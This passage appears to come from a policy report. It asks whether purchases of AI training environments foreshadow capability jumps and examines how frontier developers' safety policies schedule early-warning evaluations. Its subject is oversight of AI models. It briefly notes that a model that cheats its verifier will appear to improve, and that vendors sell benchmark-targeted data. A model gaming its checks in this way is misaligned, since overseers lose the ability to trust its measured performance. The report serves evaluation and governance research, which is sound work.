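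Other large figures cover more than environments. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, says each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, which includes ordinary labelling. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, valued the business of experts training AI at $17 billion or more. Gold's examples include people who grade a chatbot's medical answers, and much of that work involves no simulated workplace.

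Scale AI, another large data company, gives better evidence of the trend. Its head of product for environments said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) presents this as a shift across the industry. But the figures are one company's recollection, and the share would also rise if the company's other work shrank. The same manager said developers were diverging, with some concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer uses. A breakdown by use would be more helpful than the overall share for predicting a capability spike, but he gave no figures for it.

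### Sales to Chinese laboratories

In August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Two entrepreneurs had heard the estimate from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk investigated the trade in November and wrote that training environments make up "a chunk" of these sales. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

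Known sales account for only a small part of the estimated $500 million. Roko's Basilisk reports that the vendor AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them. Mercor's share comes to about $25 million a year if its revenue was spread evenly over the first half of the year. Huxiu estimates China's entire core budget for high-end data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or just under $300 million. The two estimates may define the market differently, but American sales of $500 million are hard to reconcile with a smaller national budget.

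The trade in training environments can spread a capability from one developer to another. Reselling an environment costs the vendor almost nothing, and ChinaTalk says Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. This saves the computing they would otherwise use to test bad ones. An exclusive contract prevents direct resale, but the vendor still knows which mistakes to avoid. A purchase by one developer might therefore be an early sign of progress at another.

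SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that environments from Surge AI had played a large part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Both models were already out by then, so the report could not have predicted their improvement.

There is less evidence about dangerous domains. Roko's Basilisk says Tencent prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. A request shows interest before training starts, so it is a better early sign than a sales total. But EconoTimes notes that ChinaTalk's investigation didn't establish that any reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology. The investigation's evidence of Mercor's sales to Alibaba concerned software engineering.

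### Investment dates and measured gains

News of investment has to come before a gain to count as an advance signal, and it should also predict the gain better than the existing trend does. The table compares the dates of the news and the gains in four domains, using the scores and releases from earlier sections.

| Domain | Reported investment | Measured gain | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Anthropic's discussion of $1 billion, September 2025 | o1's contest rating is double GPT-4o's, September 2024 | None, a year late |
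| Computer use | Anthropic's contracts, reported January 2026 | OpenAI's score rises from 38.2% to 64.7%, February 2026 | About a month |
| Office work | Builders expect rapid growth, early 2026 | No gain over GPT-5.2 in February 2026; a vendor reports a gain in September | Several months at most |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI discloses targeted training, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months |

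Spending on training environments failed most clearly as an advance signal for coding, because o1 appeared before outsiders had heard of large environment budgets. Coding kept improving after the spending was reported in 2025, but anyone extending the existing trend would have predicted that without knowing about the spending.

The timing looks better for computer use, but Wing VC named Anthropic as the largest buyer, while the gain in score comes from OpenAI. OpenAI had also signed contracts worth millions of dollars for environments and human data, but the report gives no separate figure for computer use. Before March 2025, task lengths in computer use were already growing about as fast as those in software, so the reported contracts can't explain when that growth began.

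For office work, the evidence of a later gain comes from Mercor. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model, whose pass@1 on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor describes environments as simulated workplaces, so at least some of the tasks were probably office work. At the prices above, the tasks would have cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million and the computing about $4.6 million. Unlike the spending totals, this result links a known number of tasks to a gain. But it comes from a company that sells such tasks, and it shows only that the training worked, not that the gain could have been predicted, because the number of tasks became public along with the score.

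In cybersecurity, the two-month warning is probably a coincidence. OpenAI disclosed its targeted training the day it released the resulting model, so the disclosure gave no advance warning of that model's abilities. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security, so someone watching only for security environments would have missed that model too. Heavy spending on coding might have been a clue, but only to someone who already expected security skills to follow from coding.

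Four domains are too few to test the signal properly, and the sample is biased because reporters write about spending in fields where models are already doing well. To find out how often the signal gives a false alarm, we would also need domains where companies bought many tasks but the models barely improved, and those purchases rarely make the news.

### Why spending can mislead

Demand for training environments may follow ability. Buyers want tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, so they tend to buy in domains where it has begun to make progress. Spending and scores would then rise together even if spending gave outsiders no advance warning. But a model with a 2% pass rate looks incapable on most tests, so a purchase at that stage could still come well before reliable performance.

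Secrecy is another problem, because it is part of what buyers pay for. A developer that pays four or five times the normal price for exclusive tasks has an obvious reason not to announce them. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly because the files might reveal how developers build their models (Kannegieter, *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*). If that was the reason, vendors' records could reveal a lot about future abilities, but developers will try to keep them private.

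Developers can also build training environments themselves instead of buying them. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies had recently started doing much more of this, which saves the vendor's margin and keeps priorities confidential. An investor quoted in Shafaq News' *AI race fuels $1B push for training environments* said the difficulty of the work still pushes developers towards outside suppliers. In-house work matters most for AI research, where the developer's own staff are the experts. An outsider who tracked only purchases could miss a capability spike in that domain.

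Automation may further weaken the link between money and training. Developers such as DeepSeek already train partly on synthetic environments. Dagher reports that Mercor's chief executive said the company spends more on running AI models than on its employees, although that comparison leaves out its many contractors. According to ChinaTalk, an environment loses value as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a strong model build a similar one. Spending could then fall even as models train more. The amount of computing used for training in each domain would be a better measure, because training uses computing even when the tasks are free.

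Finally, higher benchmark scores can be misleading. Huxiu reports that some vendors sell data closely related to particular benchmarks so that developers can raise their scores. An observer would see investment followed by higher scores, as expected, although the model might be no better at the work the benchmark represents.

### Job advertisements, catalogues and partnerships

Some job advertisements identify a domain, though not a budget. Anthropic and xAI have advertised jobs building environments. A company usually has to advertise before it can hire, so these advertisements might give months of notice. They also cover in-house work that purchase records miss. But a developer that advertises for biologists may want them to build practice tasks, test for danger or design safeguards, and it may not specify which.

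Vendors' recruitment has a similar weakness as a signal. Gold reports that Mercor has contracts with experts in medicine, law and finance, but also in comedy, sports and wine. Such a wide range gives little indication of where training will concentrate. A sudden search for hundreds of people in one speciality would be stronger evidence.

Catalogues of training environments show what developers could buy. The startup Prime Intellect, for example, publicly offers rewards for building environments, and its list includes AI research tasks and textbook questions. Anyone can check such a list monthly to see when a new domain appears. However, the list doesn't show whether a leading developer trains on those environments, and the most valuable tasks may be missing because one customer has bought them exclusively.

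A partnership shows which developer is working in which field. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, a company that makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners often help to build environments or tasks, but they don't know the details. A partnership may just connect a finished model to a product.

A detailed request to vendors, such as Tencent's, is probably the most useful of these signals because it identifies the domain and the buyer before the tasks exist. Such requests usually stay private, and reporters learned of Tencent's only from people in the trade.

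### What developers would have to disclose

A proper test would require developers to record, for each domain and each quarter:

- the number of new tasks, including those built in-house or by AI models, and the date when training on them began
- the computing used to train on them
- the model's pass rate on them at the start
- its scores before and after, on private tests in that domain and in domains that received no new tasks

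At the start of each quarter, researchers could predict which domains would improve faster than their previous trend, once from the training records and once from past scores alone. If the records didn't improve the predictions, spending would be no use as an advance signal, even if it closely tracked progress in hindsight. Private tests would guard against the benchmark packages that Huxiu describes.

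Developers would object to publishing their spending on training environments because it would reveal their plans to competitors. An outside auditor could hold the records and release them after a delay. The delayed records would be enough to test the signal on past data, but using it as a live warning would require giving someone access before training finished.

Vendors could supply part of the record. Dagher proposes requiring them to establish, before each sale, who owns the customer and what the data will be used to train. He wants to keep American data from Chinese developers, but the same paperwork could show which domains each customer was buying for. Because so much of the market is concentrated in four companies, a few sets of records would cover most outside purchases, though not in-house or automated work.

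Ordinary financial reporting is unlikely to be detailed enough. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, ahead of a planned stock market listing, and listed companies must publish regular accounts. But a total for research and development wouldn't show whether the company had bought 10,000 spreadsheet tasks or 10,000 tasks in breaking into computer networks.

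## Consequences for early-warning tests

Outsiders can rarely see what a model has practised, so they depend on developers to detect that a dangerous ability is approaching. The largest developers publish safety policies that explain how they try to do this. Most of the 12 policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set thresholds and compare test results with them. Such tests give advance warning only if models keep gaining easier skills before dangerous ones, and only if developers test often enough to examine a model after it gains the first and before it gains the second.

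### What the policies assume about order

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies most openly on easier tests. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have become dangerous. If the model scores below these thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts.

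OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but it retests an incremental update only if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. In both cases, someone has to notice the increase before the requirement for retesting or extra safety measures applies.

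Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting this framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions tougher safeguards when OpenAI scales up post-training, which is all training after text prediction, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished revision, and it classified GPT-6 Astra under the existing framework.

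Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no fixed set of warning tests, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold concerns AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, which it thinks suits current models and is easier to assess. These tests can give warning for the other fields if models automate AI research first. Targeted training in another field could reverse that order, though no system described so far could replace a large research team. Anthropic also focuses on AI research because automating it could make every other threat develop very quickly, a reason that doesn't depend on the order.

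Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also analyses a newly released model separately if the model is "significantly more capable" than the models already covered. The rule doesn't specify whether a large capability gain in one domain is enough.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to treating post-training as a trigger. Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model, and sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level. This safety buffer should be wide enough that a model can't cross it before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

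After a post-training run, Google also checks whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment. This check uses general benchmarks, which could easily miss a large gain in one narrow ability. If Google averaged 20 test scores and only one rose, by 40 points, the average would rise by just two points. Google may add short versions of its early-warning tests at this stage, but the framework doesn't require them.

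The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves most of these choices to the developer. It calls for lighter tests at trigger points during development, and the developer can define those points by time, computing power or stage of training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the code, sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

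| Policy | Easier tests | When testing or analysis repeats | Is post-training a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated stand-ins for each dangerous ability | Before each major release | Only if capability rises unexpectedly |
| Anthropic | Not fixed, but AI research stands in for other fields | Every 3–6 months, and for a much more capable model | Not by itself |
| Google | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds | Before a first release and after material changes | Yes, for a check based partly on general benchmarks |
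| EU code | Developer's choice | Before release and at points the developer sets | If the developer chooses it |

### Why compute is a poor trigger

Anthropic used to tie retesting to computing power. Its original 2023 policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more processing, rose fourfold. The policy also set a time limit, which Anthropic (2026) says it extended from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed testing.

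The original policy also included a sixfold "scaling buffer", intended to keep a model safely below a threshold until its next test. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its methods. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

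Reinforcement learning weakens that argument. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing on text prediction and five on each run of targeted reinforcement learning. Reaching four times the original total would take another 300 units, enough for 60 of these runs. In its framework, OpenAI gives a similar reason for testing more often, saying that reasoning advances can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

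Progress during reinforcement learning may not be smooth either. In the DELTA experiment, the total computing power used would have risen steadily while performance stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly jumped.

A developer could convert the improvement into effective compute by estimating how much more text-prediction training would have produced the same scores. This would catch a capability spike only if the developer had already tested the right domain, so the test score would be the trigger and the compute figure would add little. Compute is still useful for deciding which companies and models need testing. The EU's AI Act uses it this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

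### How much warning a precursor gives

As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators treat a model as dangerous when it can complete eight-hour tasks in some domain half the time, and they use success on two-hour tasks as the warning. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings. If time horizons double every four months, evaluators have eight months between the warning and the danger threshold. Targeted training that halves the doubling time would cut this to four months.

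Evaluators won't usually test on the day the model reaches two hours, so they lose some of that time. The table assumes that the model improves steadily, that evaluators test it at regular intervals, and that it is equally likely to reach the two-hour mark at any point between two tests.

| Time between tests | Warning with an 8-month gap | Warning with a 4-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7–8 months, average 7.5 | 3–4 months, average 3.5 |
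| 3 months | 5–8 months, average 6.5 | 1–4 months, average 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2–8 months, average 5 | 0–4 months, average 1.3 |

With six months between tests, doubling the speed of progress cuts the average warning from 5 months to 1.3. In a third of cases, no test falls in the four months between the first skill and the second, so evaluators learn about both at once.

Released models also improve in steps. If the horizon doubles every two months and a developer releases a model every six months, each release has eight times the horizon of the last. A model at 90 minutes, below the warning level, would be followed by one at 12 hours. That single release would cover the whole gap, so only tests on unreleased versions could provide a warning.

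Measurement error makes early warning harder. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's software time horizon spanned much more than a factor of four, so evaluators with similar uncertainty couldn't reliably distinguish a model with a two-hour horizon from one with an eight-hour horizon.

The gap may also matter less to someone who can retry. On METR's usual curve, a model with a two-hour horizon already completes about 23% of eight-hour tasks. Retries would raise its chance of succeeding at least once, though by less than if the attempts were independent. A threshold set at 50% success on one attempt could therefore give warning too late.

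### Components instead of companions

The most direct remedy is to test for the skills that a dangerous ability requires, instead of skills that usually appear alongside it. Google already defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm. In a related proposal, *Precursory Capabilities* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) would break each dangerous ability into the smaller abilities it requires and have developers share more information as a model gets closer to it. Policy researchers sometimes call the dangerous ability itself a "tripwire", because reaching it should oblige the developer to act.

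Evaluators would have to track whichever necessary skill the model acquires last. A model may have known enough about computer security for years and still be unable to manage a long attack, so a test of its knowledge would have given a warning too early and then stopped being informative. An average across several skills can give a warning too late, because it can fall while the one skill that matters improves, as in Tsiokos's board game.

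This remedy mostly takes expert time, since someone has to work out how an attacker would do the task and which component skills each route requires. The list can also be wrong, because a tool may supply a missing component, as Gemini did for AlphaProof, or the model may find a method that does not need one of the listed components. Evaluators should therefore test a component with the tools an attacker would have, and look for a route that avoids it.

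Developers could also write the assumption down, which takes little effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) builds on an earlier argument that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For a warning test, the developer could explain why the easier skill should come first and which kinds of training would change that order, so that other people could object before the test failed.

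### Testing the dangerous task itself

Evaluators could test the whole task, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its simulated networks, instead of assuming that abilities arrive in a particular order. This is practical in cybersecurity but much harder in biology, where a realistic test may need a laboratory. OpenAI reserves laboratory studies for its occasional "deep dives", partly because it now releases models too often to run them for every release.

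Small samples are another problem. A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Builders of training tasks consider a 2% success rate enough to start training, and ruling that out would take about 150 failures in a row.

The more basic objection is that success on the whole task comes too late to be a warning. Some measures of AI research have the same weakness. One of OpenAI's criteria for its Critical level of self-improvement, which it calls a "lagging indicator", is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Partial credit for completed steps helps, as it did with the institute's 32-step attack, but if the last few steps are the hardest, a developer can't easily tell how much time is left before a model can complete the whole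 task.

### Training towards the threat before testing

A developer can also train a copy of the model for the dangerous task and then test the copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning before testing when the company plans to release the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune the model too. The test could also be useful for a closed model, because the developer's next round of training may accidentally move the model in the same direction, and the copy's results would estimate what that round could achieve. The usual argument against testing closed models this way is that attackers can't retrain them, but that doesn't address the developer's own training.

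At the prices given earlier, practice on 1,000 tasks would cost roughly $2.6 million to $4.4 million per domain, mostly for computing. A leading developer could afford this for a few domains, but probably not before every small update. The practice would also produce a more dangerous model, which the developer would have to guard or delete.

A failed attempt could also give false reassurance if the practice tasks are poor. OpenAI treats the result of any single effort to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. A trained copy may therefore be most useful for proving that a threshold is within reach, which takes only one success. How much a failure shows depends on how hard the developer tried.

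### Testing during reinforcement learning

Testing before release can miss what happens during a long training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still developing the framework.

Developers already have some of the necessary data, because the verifier scores every rollout during training and so provides a running record of the pass rate in each environment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better training metrics could help identify concerning models. A rise in the pass rate from zero to 2% would be an especially useful sign, because the task is then becoming trainable. Where the verifier gives only pass or fail, a separate partial-credit score could show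 progress while the pass rate is flat.

These records cover only the domains the model practises in, and a model that cheats will appear to improve. A developer would still need separate tests in dangerous domains, and running them at ten points during training would cost about ten times as much as running them once. A half-trained model may also fail these tests because its answers are hard to read, as R1-Zero's were.

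The biggest drawback of testing may be delay. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it did smaller training runs and evaluations. It mainly wanted to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards, but a developer could use the same approach to test for dangerous abilities. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure is only a rough guide to what developers will accept for testing, because monitoring watches what a model does and doesn't test what it could do. A company that expects competitors to keep training has an incentive to test less.

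### Reporting what a model practised

If developers reported which domains they had trained a model in, evaluators would know which warning tests to distrust. A low score on a biology test is less reliable if the developer has trained the model on thousands of biology tasks than if it has trained the model only on spreadsheets.

Under current policies, Anthropic may leave details of its training methods out of its public risk reports to protect trade secrets. Outside reviewers would get an almost complete copy, but Anthropic has to arrange a review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits something important. A capability spike in biology or cybersecurity would not by itself require a review.

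Developers could give this information to an auditor without publishing it, as they could with records of spending. Deciding what counts as a domain is harder. Fixing a program's memory errors is ordinary software work, but it also teaches much of what a model needs to find security flaws, so a developer could truthfully report no security training and still produce a model that was very good at security. Broad labels would hide this, but detailed ones would reveal more to competitors. Auditors might do better to examine a random sample of tasks and judge for themselves which dangerous skills the tasks could improve.

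### The case for keeping the easy tests

Developers still have reason to test easier skills. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every version of a model, which nobody could do with a laboratory study. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the leaders, starts with low-cost tests for this reason. A company whose model is far below a general threshold can save the expensive tests for later.

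The order in which abilities improve within a domain may also be quite dependable. Under GRPO, component skills should usually improve before the abilities that combine them, and in cybersecurity they did. A high score on an easy test is therefore a good reason to investigate further, though a low score is weak reassurance.

An example with invented numbers shows how much less reassuring a failed warning test can become after targeted training. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Of models that have crossed it, 95% pass the warning test, as do 40% of those that haven't. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.9%. Suppose instead that targeted training has weakened the link between the tested ability and the dangerous one, so that only 60% of dangerous models pass. The same failing score then lowers the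 chance only to about 7%.

A developer could use this difference to set its testing budget, running the cheap tests in every domain and adding end-to-end tests, or tests of a specially trained copy, where it had recently added many training tasks. This would cost less than testing every domain thoroughly, but the developer would need to know which tasks build which skills. Given Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Mythos Preview, the rule would have worked for that model only if the company had counted coding practice as security practice.
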